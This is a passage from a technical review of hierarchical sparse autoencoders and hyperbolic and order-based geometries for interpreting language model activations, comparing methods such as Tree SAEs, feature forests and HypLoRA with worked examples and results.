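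The evidence from real models is more mixed. On four vision models, matching pursuit explained more variance than flat SAEs at comparable sparsity. For language, Costa and colleagues give preliminary results for a model with about a million parameters, using 100 active latents. When they allowed more active latents than in training, the matching-pursuit SAE's error kept falling, while a top-k SAE's error rose sharply. They did not measure absorption on that model. *Tree SAE* did so on GPT-2 small, and found that matching pursuit reconstructed best of the methods compared but had more absorption than a flat top-k SAE. The shortcut through a whole-concept atom is one possible explanation.

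### Giving atoms parents

The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues, or H-SAE, stores the links explicitly. Each atom in a top-level SAE has a small SAE of its own, called an expert, for variation within its concept. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Bigl( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, S_j(V_j x) \Bigr).$$

The matrix $V_j$ maps the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions. The small SAE $S_j$ then selects one of 16 or 64 sub-atoms in that space, and $U_j$ maps the result back. For "corgi", the top level would supply the dog vector and the dog expert would add a correction for the breed. This design closely follows Park and colleagues' theory, including their prediction that the alternatives within a category occupy a low-dimensional space.

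An expert runs only when its general atom is among the top $k$, so a sub-atom cannot contribute without its parent. This also saves computation. A dictionary with 16,000 general atoms and 16 sub-atoms for each has more than 250,000 sub-atoms, but only $k$ experts run for each activation.

The meaning of the links is less certain. Muchane and colleagues add the top-level reconstruction error to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, to encourage general atoms that are useful without their experts, but nothing requires a sub-atom to be a kind of its parent. In their examples, "Stanford" sits under "Bay Area", and the sub-atoms for airports include US airports, airport size and the token "airport". An expert also selects a sub-atom whenever its parent is active, even if none fits. Muchane and colleagues observed that irrelevant sub-atoms usually activate weakly, so a reader has to consider how strongly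 a sub-atom is active as well as whether it is active.

They compared H-SAEs with flat top-k SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, with $k = 32$ for both. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better and showed less absorption, and their absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary expanded. The better reconstruction is partly due to a larger budget, because each of the 32 general latents can have an active sub-latent, for up to 64 active latents against the flat SAE's 32. A comparison with a flat SAE at $k = 64$ would show more clearly how much the tree itself contributes.

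The H-SAE also had somewhat less duplication of features across languages than the flat SAE. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features on the last token of a sentence with those on the last token of its translation. Between English and French, the two sets differed on average by 8.4 features out of a maximum of 16 with the H-SAE, and by 9.8 with the flat SAE. The H-SAE did better on all six language pairs they tried, but much of the duplication remained.

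Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, link complete SAEs of different sizes into what they call a feature forest. Each SAE reconstructs the activation independently. Every 5,000 training steps, each atom takes the most similar atom in the next smaller SAE as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which remain unattached. A structural loss then pulls each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's:

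$$\Bigl\| z_p\, d_p - \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{children}(p)} z_c\, d_c \Bigr\|_2^2 .$$

Training also randomly swaps some parents for the sum of their children when computing the reconstruction. Luo and colleagues give the swap rate as 5%, although their printed formula, taken literally, would swap 95% of parents. The structural loss reduced the mismatch between a parent's firing and that of its children more than the swaps did. Their measure of this mismatch was 21.3 with both mechanisms, 22.2 without the swaps and 29.7 without the structural loss.

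This forest decomposes activations differently from the H-SAE. If corgi is the only active child of dog, the structural loss pulls the corgi contribution towards the entire dog contribution rather than a small correction to it. The levels are alternative descriptions of the same activation at different resolutions, so they are not added together.

With about 50 active latents and 16,384 atoms on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the forest explained 71.0% of the variance and independently trained SAEs explained 71.2%. On an absorption benchmark where higher is better, the forest scored 0.922 and the flat baseline 0.844. This advantage appeared only in larger dictionaries. With 2,048 atoms, the forest scored 0.983 and the baseline 0.988. Luo and colleagues also linked the independently trained SAEs after training, using the same similarity rule. Compared with these linked SAEs, parents and children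 in the jointly trained forest fired together more often, and a language model judge accepted more of the forest's pairs as hierarchical. But the design guarantees only that no atom has more than one parent, so a corgi latent can still fire when its dog parent does not.

A Tree SAE rules that out. It divides the atoms into layers and gives each atom either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent at all. If $s_c$ is the encoder's proposed value for a child $c$ with parent $p$, then

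$$z_c = \begin{cases} s_c & \text{if } z_p > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Applying this gate along a chain gives the same rule as Jenatton and colleagues, except that training can revise the tree. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after the first layer, after the first two, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. The gate ensures that a child fires only when its parent does, while the loss encourages the parent to represent something relevant to the child. *Tree SAE* argues that, in a simplified case with one parent and one child, the ordinary reconstruction loss allows an unrelated parent but the cumulative loss does not. The trained trees still contain some unrelated pairs.

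Because of the gate, a child attached to an inactive or unsuitable parent may never fire and so never learn. Training reassigns children that have not fired for ten million tokens. It adds up the reconstruction error on inputs where each parent fires, divides that total by the parent's number of children, and uses the allocation that makes the smallest share as large as possible. If two parents have totals of 100 and 30 and there are four children to place, the first gets three and the second gets one, for shares of about 33 and 30. Halfway through training, any children still unused are detached from their parents and become ordinary latents.

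In a four-layer Tree SAE with 32 active latents, reassignment reduced the proportion of unused latents in one layer from 8% to almost zero. Tree SAEs still have more unused latents than competing designs. Reassignment also allocates children by error, so a parent that fires often or reconstructs poorly receives more of them, whether or not its concept has more subtypes.

The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 24,576 atoms and between 32 and 80 active latents. Across that range, Tree SAEs had less absorption than a flat top-k SAE and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were at least dividing up the parent's inputs rather than duplicating one another.

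### "Corgi" in a flat dictionary and in a tree

A constructed example shows which parts of a Tree SAE matter. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $u$ represents dog and $v$ represents what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Let the activation for "corgi" be $x = 3u + 2v$, ignoring the rest of the sentence the word appears in. The squared length of $x$ is 13.

A flat SAE with atoms $u$ and $v$ can represent this activation as dog at strength 3 plus the corgi refinement at strength 2. An SAE with atoms $u$ and $w = (3u + 2v)/\sqrt{13}$ can represent it as the whole-corgi atom $w$ at strength 3.6, leaving the dog latent inactive, which is called absorption. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second uses one latent instead of two, so pressure for sparsity favours it.

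A two-layer Tree SAE could have dog in the first layer and corgi as its child in the second. The table gives the squared error after each layer for three ways of encoding the same activation.

| Encoding | Dog latent | Corgi latent | Error after layer 1 | Error after layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog plus the refinement $v$ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dog barely active, whole-corgi atom $w$ | about 0 | 3.6 | about 13 | about 0 | about 13 |
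| Dog inactive, so corgi cannot fire | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The gate prevents the flat SAE's encoding, in which corgi fires alone. On its own, the gate would still allow the encoding in the second row, where dog is active but contributes almost nothing. The penalty on error after the first layer discourages that encoding.

A Matryoshka SAE with dog in its first block is also penalized for leaving dog silent, even without a gate. Its total error is 4 with dog at 3 and the refinement at 2, but 13 with dog silent and the whole-corgi atom at 3.6. This suggests that the coarse-to-fine loss provides most of the protection against absorption and that the gate mainly adds a recorded link. The similar absorption results for Tree and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small fit this interpretation but don't isolate the two mechanisms.

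The gate can also block a latent that should be active, which this example doesn't show. If the encoder fails to detect dog in an unusual sentence about corgis, the Tree SAE loses corgi as well, whereas a flat SAE could still use its corgi latent. If training had attached corgi to an atom for the British royal family, the gate would block the corgi latent in most sentences about the breed.

### The tree is an assumption

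A method that requires parents will assign them whether or not the model organizes its concepts in a tree. Each general atom in an H-SAE has 16 or 64 sub-atoms because the designer chose that number. In the feature forest, 80% of eligible atoms receive a parent because the cut-off is a percentile, so the best 80% would enter the tree even if every match were poor. We therefore cannot use the fraction left outside to infer how much of the model is hierarchical.

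The existing comparisons only partly address this. The synthetic tests by Bussmann and colleagues and Costa and colleagues used data generated from a tree, so they show that the methods can recover a hierarchy, but not that they would find none in data without one. The baseline of Luo and colleagues tests whether joint training improves the links, but it also builds a forest by assigning most atoms a parent. A more demanding control would train the same architecture on artificial activations whose features have similar frequencies but no nesting, and check whether its links look worse. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining mismatches between parents and children could come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

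Defenders can reply that if forcing a tree on the activations did serious damage, reconstruction should get clearly worse, but in these experiments it gets only slightly worse or even improves. This is a fair point against the view that trees are harmful, but it is weak evidence that a particular tree is correct, because a large dictionary can reconstruct the same activations in many ways and several different trees might do equally well.

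A more specific problem is that some concepts have several parents. A Tree SAE stores one parent per child, no two parents in the feature forest can share a child, and each expert in an H-SAE belongs to one general atom. None of these designs can place a single "pet dog" atom under both pet and dog.

A linear dictionary can often represent a pet dog by activating its pet and dog atoms together, without a separate atom for the combination. This is enough when the combination means no more than its parts. It fails when the model represents something further about pet dogs, such as veterinary insurance or being allowed on the sofa, because that information needs its own atom, which has two natural parents.

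The older sparse-coding framework can accommodate both parents. If the groups for pet and dog each include pet dog, setting either group to zero also removes pet dog, so it can be active only when both parents are. But the two groups then overlap without either containing the other, so they no longer form the tree that made the original algorithm fast. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) describes the resulting computation as harder but still efficient when the penalty uses the largest absolute value in each group. A Tree SAE could similarly check several parents before opening a gate. Learning which parents to check would be harder, because each additional parent is another condition that can wrongly keep the child inactive.

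## The case for hyperbolic dictionaries

The linear designs with a built-in tree store hierarchy as an ordering or a list of links, while a hyperbolic dictionary would store it as distances. General concepts would sit near the centre of a curved space and specific ones farther out, with each concept close to its parent and far from concepts on other branches. Training would not need to assign each atom exactly one parent, but the benefit for "pet dog" is limited because a point can only be close to both "pet" and "dog" if those two are fairly close to each other.

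The main argument for hyperbolic space is that it has more room for a tree's branches than flat space does. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* considers a regular tree in which the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. Suppose the root has three children and every other node has two, so that level ten has 1,536 nodes, and we space them evenly around a circle of radius 10. In the flat plane, the circle's circumference is about 63, which leaves 0.04 between neighbours and pushes unrelated leaves together. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the circumference is $2\pi \sinh 10$, or about 69,000, which leaves 45.

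This comparison uses two dimensions, but a language model's activations have thousands. Volume in $n$-dimensional flat space grows with radius as $r^n$, so crowding is a much smaller problem when $n$ is large. The counting argument is therefore strongest for small displays and compressed representations.

### Distances that run through the parent

The Poincaré ball represents hyperbolic space as the set of all vectors shorter than 1. The distance between two of them is

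$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

The denominator shrinks as either point approaches the edge, so a small step there covers a large distance, and the edge is infinitely far away.

Suppose mammal is at the centre of the ball, and dog and cat are both at radius $r$, at right angles to each other. Each is then a distance $\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ from mammal. In a tree, the only route from dog to cat passes through mammal, so the distance between them is the sum of their distances to mammal. The table shows how closely the ball approximates this.

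| Radius of both siblings | Direct distance | Distance through the parent | Ratio | Ratio in flat space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

In flat space, the direct route is $1/\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the detour, however far out the siblings are. In the ball, both routes keep growing as the siblings move outward, but the difference between them levels off at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the ratio approaches 1. Siblings separated by a smaller angle have to be farther out for the ratio to get as close to 1. At 10 degrees, the difference levels off at about 4.9. A concept with many children therefore needs long edges in a low-dimensional ball, because some of the children will be separated by small angles.

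The distance formula is symmetric, so only the radius can indicate whether dog is a kind of mammal or the reverse. *Poincaré Embeddings* points out that this lets an embedding capture both similarity and hierarchy without labelled parent-child pairs. But radius only ranks concepts by how general they are, so furniture can be closer to the centre than dog even though a dog isn't a kind of furniture.

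### How to add vectors in a curved space

An activation is an ordinary vector, so a hyperbolic method needs a way into the ball and a way back. The standard tools come from Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks*. For curvature −1, the exponential map at the centre takes a flat vector $v$ into the ball, and the logarithmic map reverses it:

$$\exp_0(v) = \tanh(\|v\|)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \log_0(y) = \tanh^{-1}(\|y\|)\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

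Both maps preserve direction and change only length. Vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 go to radii of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995. Beyond a length of about 9, the radius rounds to exactly 1 in single-precision arithmetic, which puts the point at infinity. Activations can be much longer than that, so a practical method has to scale them down first.

Ordinary addition doesn't work inside the ball because the sum of two points can fall outside it. Ganea and colleagues use Möbius addition, which always gives another point in the ball:

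$$x \oplus y = \frac{(1 + 2\,x\cdot y + \|y\|^2)\,x + (1 - \|x\|^2)\,y}{1 + 2\,x\cdot y + \|x\|^2\|y\|^2}.$$

For vectors near the centre, this is close to ordinary addition, but farther out the order matters. With $x = (0.5, 0)$ and $y = (0, 0.5)$, $x \oplus y$ is about $(0.59, 0.35)$ and $y \oplus x$ is about $(0.35, 0.59)$. These have the same length but are 28 degrees apart. If both vectors have length 0.9, the results are 78 degrees apart, because the first term almost completely determines the direction. Specific concepts are supposed to sit near the edge, so they would be the most affected.

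Möbius addition isn't associative either, so with three terms the result can depend on which two are added first. This also makes removing a feature harder. Subtracting $x$ from the left of $x \oplus y$ gives back $y$, but subtracting $y$ from the right gives about $(0.69, 0.07)$ instead of $x = (0.5, 0)$. With an ordinary dictionary, researchers can test a feature by subtracting its contribution and running the rest of the model, without knowing when the decoder added it.

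To multiply a point $a$ by a number $z$, written $z \otimes a$, one maps $a$ out of the ball to a flat vector, multiplies that vector by $z$ and maps the result back. This moves the point along its radius.

### Rebuilding activations inside the ball

The more ambitious design performs the whole decomposition in hyperbolic space. It scales the activation, maps it into the ball and computes the latents there. It then combines the atoms $a_i$ by Möbius operations and maps the result back:

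$$\hat{x} = \log_0\bigl( (z_1 \otimes a_1) \oplus (z_2 \otimes a_2) \oplus \cdots \bigr).$$

A hyperbolic encoder could nest concepts in ways a flat one can't. Each ReLU latent fires on a flat half-space, and one half-space fits inside another only if their boundaries are parallel, so bird and mammal can't be non-overlapping half-spaces inside animal. They can be in hyperbolic space, using the hyperplanes defined by Ganea and colleagues. In the two-dimensional disk, these hyperplanes are diameters or arcs that meet the edge at right angles, and each cuts off a cap of the disk. If the animal cap covers the edge from 0 to 120 degrees, a mammal cap from 10 to 60 degrees and a bird cap from 70 to 110 degrees both fit inside it without overlapping.

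A curved encoder could therefore give every child a firing region inside its parent's. This would rule out absorption across the whole space, as long as training learned the right nesting and no top-k rule later switched off the parent. Such nesting doesn't strictly require hyperbolic geometry, though. In the original coordinates, a latent in this encoder fires when the activation is long enough and points close enough to a chosen direction, and an encoder in flat space could use the same rule directly.

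The decoder is harder to justify. If it combines atoms by Möbius addition, the sum depends on the order in which they are added. General to specific is a natural order for animal, mammal and dog, but dog, plural noun and formal tone, which can all describe the same token, have no such order.

A designer could avoid the problem by mapping the atoms out of the ball, adding them as ordinary vectors and mapping the sum back in. But the final logarithmic map then undoes the exponential map:

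$$\log_0\Bigl(\exp_0\Bigl(\sum_i z_i \log_0(a_i)\Bigr)\Bigr) = \sum_i z_i \log_0(a_i).$$

The result is an ordinary linear decoder with atoms $\log_0(a_i)$. Hyperbolic geometry could still affect the encoder or the training loss, but not how atoms combine.

Other options fall between these two. *Hyperbolic Neural Networks++* (2020) describes a second kind of hyperbolic addition. In the Poincaré ball, it gives the same result for two terms in either order, but sums of three still depend on grouping. A weighted hyperbolic average doesn't depend on order. But averaging interpolates between atoms instead of accumulating their contributions, so adding a weak feature would pull the reconstruction towards its atom and away from the others.

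A Möbius decoder is also a poor fit for a model that combines its features by ordinary addition. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features, each with strength 0.5. To reproduce it exactly, a Möbius decoder needs latents of about 0.37 for the feature it adds first and 0.56 for the second. Reversing the order swaps these numbers, so the latents don't accurately measure how strongly each feature is present. This would be acceptable if the model itself combined concepts by something like Möbius addition. But transformers write to their activations by ordinary addition, so anyone proposing a hyperbolic decoder has to justify using it.

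### Keeping linear atoms and curving the layout

The more modest design doesn't change how the SAE sums its atoms. Each atom keeps its direction in activation space and also gets a position in a Poincaré ball, chosen so that hyperbolic distances match some measure of how closely the atoms are related, such as how often their latents fire together. Reconstruction, steering and feature removal would work as before, and readers would get a map with general concepts near the center and specific ones near the edge.

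Computing a layout after training takes little compute and doesn't require retraining the SAE, but the layout inherits the SAE's mistakes. Because of absorption, a map based on joint firing would place Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" and "short" latents far apart, although "starts with S" should be the parent of "short". Distances between atoms aren't a safe substitute for joint firing, because atoms for the steps between concepts can all be perpendicular, and so equally far apart.

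The layout could instead influence training. A Poincaré prior would add a term to the SAE's loss that favours atoms whose relations fit a hyperbolic map, while the decoder would still add the atoms linearly. This could discourage absorption if the term lowered the loss when parent atoms fired with their children. But Matryoshka and Tree SAEs already reduce absorption without curvature, so a hyperbolic prior would have to improve on them. It would also need a comparison with the same prior in flat space, since training related atoms to fire together might account for most of the benefit.

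Researchers have proposed priors of this kind for SAEs, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a hyperbolic dictionary, with either a curved or a linear decoder, trained on a language model's activations. The case for hyperbolic dictionaries therefore has to rely on related work.

### A hyperbolic concept list for images

The most similar method is an image classifier. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) represents an image by how strongly each of a list of named concepts applies to it, then predicts the image's class from those numbers alone. A concept is active only if the image falls inside that concept's region of hyperbolic space, so most concepts are inactive, as in an SAE. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, the method classified 72.2% of images correctly. A version that measured concepts by cosine similarity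 reached 69.5% with the same image and text encoder, and 67.9% with a flat encoder trained on the same data.

The geometry also gives users a convenient way to intervene. When a user switches off "animal", the method finds the concepts inside that concept's region, such as "dog", and switches them off too. A single threshold for deciding what counts as inside didn't work at every level of the hierarchy, so Uyterlinde and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from WordNet to work out how the threshold should change with the parent's distance from the centre.

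Unlike an SAE dictionary, which learns its atoms, this method uses a list of concepts written by a language model. It also doesn't reconstruct the encoder's activations, so it never has to add concepts in curved space. Finally, it discards roughly the 20% of concepts closest to the centre, such as "object" and "entity", because they apply to too many images to help with classification. This makes sense for a classifier, but it removes the top of the hierarchy.

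The encoder had also learned to arrange images and text hierarchically in hyperbolic space before Uyterlinde and colleagues used it. Text encoders that researchers retrain on a taxonomy have the same limitation. If training places children farther from the origin of a Poincaré ball than their parents, finding them there afterwards shows that the training worked, but it provides little evidence about the activations of a language model trained only to predict text.

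### Probing ordinary models with hyperbolic distances

Probes come closer to testing ordinary models because they leave the model unchanged. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) looked for grammatical structure in BERT, an older Google language model. Linguists can draw a sentence as a dependency tree, in which each word except the root is attached to the word it modifies or completes. The probe maps BERT's activations to 64 dimensions and then into a Poincaré ball, and training adjusts the probe so that squared distances between words match the number of steps between them in the tree.

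The Poincaré probe recovered 83.7% of the links between words from the seventh layer of BERT-base, compared with 79.8% for a Euclidean probe. On a layer of the larger BERT model, the figures were 85.9% and 81.7%. The advantage was greater for longer sentences and when the probe had few dimensions, as expected from the argument about room. As Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the Poincaré probe's results approached those of the Euclidean probe.

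They also checked whether the Poincaré probe was producing trees that weren't in the embeddings. On word embeddings that carry no information about context, it recovered 25.8% of links and the Euclidean probe recovered 26.8%. This is a good control, but the Poincaré probe did outperform the Euclidean one when they put a small recurrent network in front of each, which let the probes learn to parse. It then recovered 74.1% of links from the same embeddings, compared with 68.4% for the Euclidean probe. Hyperbolic distances can evidently make trees easier to fit even when the probe has to learn much of the parsing itself. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that BERT's representation of syntax is hyperbolic.

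The probe's construction supports their caution. It applies a linear map, the exponential map and a second linear step that Chen and colleagues call theoretically redundant. It therefore uses the same kind of linear projection as the Euclidean probe and differs only in how it then measures distance. A model that stores everything as sums of directions could produce this result. The result is encouraging for a hyperbolic layout of linear atoms but gives no particular support to a hyperbolic decoder.

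The Poincaré probe also did better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with 84.9% accuracy against 81.7% on one layer of BERT and 84.2% against 83.5% on the next. Two opposite sentiments don't form a deep hierarchy, so some of the benefit may come from using a different nonlinear function, whether or not the data form a tree. Neither experiment tested relations between concepts, such as dog and animal. A dependency tree describes how the words in a sentence fit together, which is a different structure from a taxonomy of concepts.

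More recent work applies similar tools to reasoning. *HyperGuide* (2026) trains an encoder to place a language model's hidden states in a Poincaré ball, with later steps of a solution farther from the starting point. *SAGE* (2026) uses a fixed linear projection followed by the exponential map, and turns hyperbolic distances into a signal that guides the model during training. In both cases the designers chose the geometry, so a useful signal wouldn't show that the model itself organizes its reasoning hyperbolically. The blog post *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* compares Poincaré and Euclidean probes on logic problems whose proofs are linear chains of one to five steps. A chain doesn't branch, so it fits on a straight line, and the argument from exponential growth doesn't apply.

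### Moving an activation and mapping it back

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, went further and used a hyperbolic probe to change what a model does. They trained the probe to order hidden states by the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy. When this uncertainty is high at a token while the model solves a mathematics problem, the method moves the embedded state a fixed hyperbolic distance towards the region of confident states, then searches for a change to the original activation that produces the same movement.

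Their probe has only 128 dimensions, so many different changes to the activation would produce the intended movement. The method finds a small one by solving a sequence of linear approximations, and the edited activations matched the intended movement to within 0.0001 on average. The results of a hyperbolic method can therefore be converted back into activations for an ordinary language model. This would be harder with a hyperbolic dictionary, which would have to reconstruct the whole activation instead of making a small edit.

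Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, hyperbolic steering improved accuracy by 0.64 percentage points on average, or by 0.50 when averaged over three separately trained probes. Steering with a Euclidean probe trained the same way reduced accuracy by 0.21 points, and random changes of the same size reduced it by 0.07. On a larger test of one model with 5,000 problems, hyperbolic steering raised accuracy from 75.8% to 76.8%, correcting 134 wrong answers but making 86 correct answers wrong.

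The gains are small but consistent. The Euclidean comparison is the right kind of control, though slightly uneven, because Zhang, Ma and colleagues tuned the step size for the hyperbolic probe and then matched the Euclidean steps to it. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the probe was trained to rank states by uncertainty and was given no hierarchy. In the Euclidean probe, the direction of increasing confidence is the same everywhere, while in the hyperbolic probe it depends on the current state. That flexibility could explain the improvement even if the activations contain no tree structure.

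### What curvature does in HypLoRA

The largest reported gains from hyperbolic geometry in ordinary language models come from fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps a layer's weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction, so the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are thin, so few parameters are trained. *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B B and colleagues, 2024) introduces a hyperbolic version called HypLoRA.

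The HypLoRA paper points out that standard hyperbolic layers would add nothing here. They apply their matrices between a logarithmic and an exponential map, and when the input and output are both ordinary activations, the maps cancel and leave $BAx$, the ordinary LoRA update. The decoder described earlier that reduces to a linear one has the same problem. HypLoRA avoids the cancellation by using the Lorentz model, which represents hyperbolic space as a curved sheet with one extra coordinate. It maps $x$ onto the sheet, applies $BA$ to all the coordinates except the extra one, recomputes the extra coordinate to keep the point on the sheet, and maps the result back.

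For a sheet of curvature $-1/K$, combining these steps gives the correction in closed form:

$$\Delta(x) = \sqrt{K}\,\sinh^{-1}\!\left( \frac{\|BAx\|}{\|x\|}\,\sinh\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{K}} \right) \frac{BAx}{\|BAx\|}.$$

For the same $A$ and $B$, HypLoRA's correction points in the same direction as LoRA's and differs only in length. Longer inputs get disproportionately large corrections. With $K = 1$ and a $BA$ that shrinks its input to a tenth of its length, HypLoRA's correction is 1.17 times as long as LoRA's when $x$ has length 1 and 2.9 times as long when $x$ has length 3.

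Yang and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic and commonsense questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent (they did not report commonsense results for the first three models).

| Model | Arithmetic, LoRA | Arithmetic, HypLoRA | Commonsense, LoRA | Commonsense, HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7 | 44.4 | – | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0 | 51.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6 | 71.2 | – | – |
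| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9 | 74.2 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 87.0 |

HypLoRA had a higher average than LoRA in every comparison, but it did worse on the easiest arithmetic set for five of the six models. Curvature also mattered. On Gemma3-4B, arithmetic accuracy was 77.8% when $K$ started at 0.5 and 75.8% when it started at 1, a difference about half as large as HypLoRA's gain over LoRA.

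Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to hierarchy. In the models they examined, tokens for specific things tend to have longer embeddings than common, general ones, so a correction that grows with length gives more weight to specific tokens. This is possible, but HypLoRA works inside the attention and feed-forward layers, and transformers usually rescale activations to similar lengths before those layers. The correction may therefore vary less between general and specific tokens than the explanation requires. The most useful control would be a flat adapter that multiplies $BAx$ by a learned function of the lengths of $x$ and $BAx$, which the baselines don't include. If such an adapter matched HypLoRA, the gains would be evidence that length-dependent corrections help, but little evidence about the role of hierarchy.

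A hyperbolic dictionary would be a more natural fit if the language model itself were hyperbolic. *HELM* (2025) proposes models that operate entirely in hyperbolic space, partly because token frequencies follow a power law that suggests a hierarchy among tokens. Such a model's activations would already be points in hyperbolic space, so a flat dictionary, rather than a hyperbolic one, would need to map them into its own space and back.

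## The case for dictionaries of regions that contain one another

Every dog is an animal, but most animals are not dogs. Distance is symmetric, so a hyperbolic layout has to rely on radius to show which concept is broader. The fourth position gives each concept a region and represents "is a kind of" as containment, which is already asymmetric. If dog lies inside mammal and mammal lies inside animal, dog must lie inside animal. Regions can also partly overlap, as pet and dog do, which a tree with one parent per concept doesn't allow.

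Researchers developed the main kinds of region to fill gaps in taxonomies such as WordNet, not to interpret language models. Most of their experiments therefore test whether a geometry can represent a hierarchy that people have already written down.

### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, argued that a symmetric distance builds a systematic error into any model of hypernymy. They gave each concept a vector of non-negative numbers and counted $a$ as a kind of $b$ when $a$ is at least as large in every coordinate:

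$$a \le b \iff a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i .$$

The inequality flips because specific concepts have larger coordinates, with the most general concept at the origin. The region for $b$ is everything at or beyond $b$ in every coordinate, a corner that extends to infinity. Learned vectors rarely obey the rule exactly, so Vendrov and colleagues penalized violations:

$$E(a, b) = \|\max(0,\, b - a)\|^2 .$$

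The penalty is zero exactly when $a$ lies in $b$'s region. Training lowers it for true pairs and pushes it above a margin for false ones.

Let animal be $(1,0)$, dog $(3,1)$ and plant $(0,4)$. The penalty for "a dog is an animal" is 0, and for "an animal is a dog" it is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. For "a dog is a plant", only the second coordinate breaks the rule, so the penalty is $3^2 = 9$.

Vendrov and colleagues trained 50-dimensional vectors on WordNet's 838,073 hypernym pairs, direct and indirect, holding out 4,000 for testing. The order embedding classified 90.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same model with cosine similarity. This is good evidence against symmetric measures for this task. But following chains of known pairs, with no learning, gave 88.2%, so the order embedding improved on that baseline by only 2.4 points.

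The advantage of order embeddings was also small when direction mattered less. Vendrov and colleagues treated a caption as more general than the image it describes and searched for the right caption among those for 1,000 images. The order embedding ranked a correct caption first 46.7% of the time, against 45.4% with cosine similarity. The task specifies which item is the caption, so the method doesn't have to determine which item is more general.

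A more basic weakness of order embeddings is that they can't represent two concepts as mutually exclusive. In the example, the point $(3,4)$ lies in the regions of both dog and plant. For any two concepts, taking the larger of their values in each coordinate gives a point that lies in both regions.

Assigning probabilities to the regions doesn't solve this. Lai and Hockenmaier had proposed setting

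$$P(a) = e^{-\sum_i a_i}, \qquad P(a \text{ and } b) = e^{-\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)} .$$

With the vectors above, the probability of dog is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. If we know that something is a plant, the probability that it is a dog rises to $e^{-3}$, or 5.0%. In *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018) proved that, for concepts represented this way, learning that one applies can never make another less likely under any probability measure that treats the coordinates independently.

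### Cones in hyperbolic space

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, objected that order embeddings also run out of room. In $n$ dimensions, no more than $n$ of these corner regions can each have unlimited space that the others don't share. They replaced the corners with cones in the Poincaré ball. Each concept is a point $x$, and its cone opens outward from there, away from the centre, with a half-width of

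$$\psi(x) = \arcsin\!\left( K\,\frac{1 - \|x\|^2}{\|x\|} \right).$$

With $K = 0.1$, a cone's half-width is 82 degrees at radius 0.1, 8.6 degrees at radius 0.5 and 1.2 degrees at radius 0.9. Ganea and colleagues derived the formula by finding the widest cones that nest, meaning that if dog lies in animal's cone, dog's whole cone does too. The penalty for a pair is the angle by which the child lies outside the parent's cone. Cones on different branches don't have to overlap, so they can represent disjoint concepts.

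They tested the cones on WordNet nouns, always training on the direct links and varying how many indirect links they added. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for ten-dimensional embeddings.

| Method | Direct links only | Plus 10% of indirect links | Plus 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré embeddings | 28.9 | 71.4 | 85.3 |
| Order embeddings | 43.0 | 69.7 | 84.1 |
| Cones in flat space | 31.3 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
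| Cones in hyperbolic space | 32.2 | 85.9 | 94.4 |

If the cones nested exactly, every indirect link would follow from the direct ones. In practice, the cones predicted indirect links well only after training on some of them, presumably because small errors accumulate along a chain of direct links.

The comparison between flat and hyperbolic cones matters more for the choice of geometry. Hyperbolic cones did better in every column, but Ganea and colleagues also report that flat cones performed on par with them when training started from the positions in a Poincaré embedding. They point out that starting this way has no mathematical justification, since points in the ball aren't Euclidean points. The result still weakens the case for hyperbolic geometry, because the final regions were flat and curvature had contributed only a good starting arrangement.

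### Boxes and probabilities

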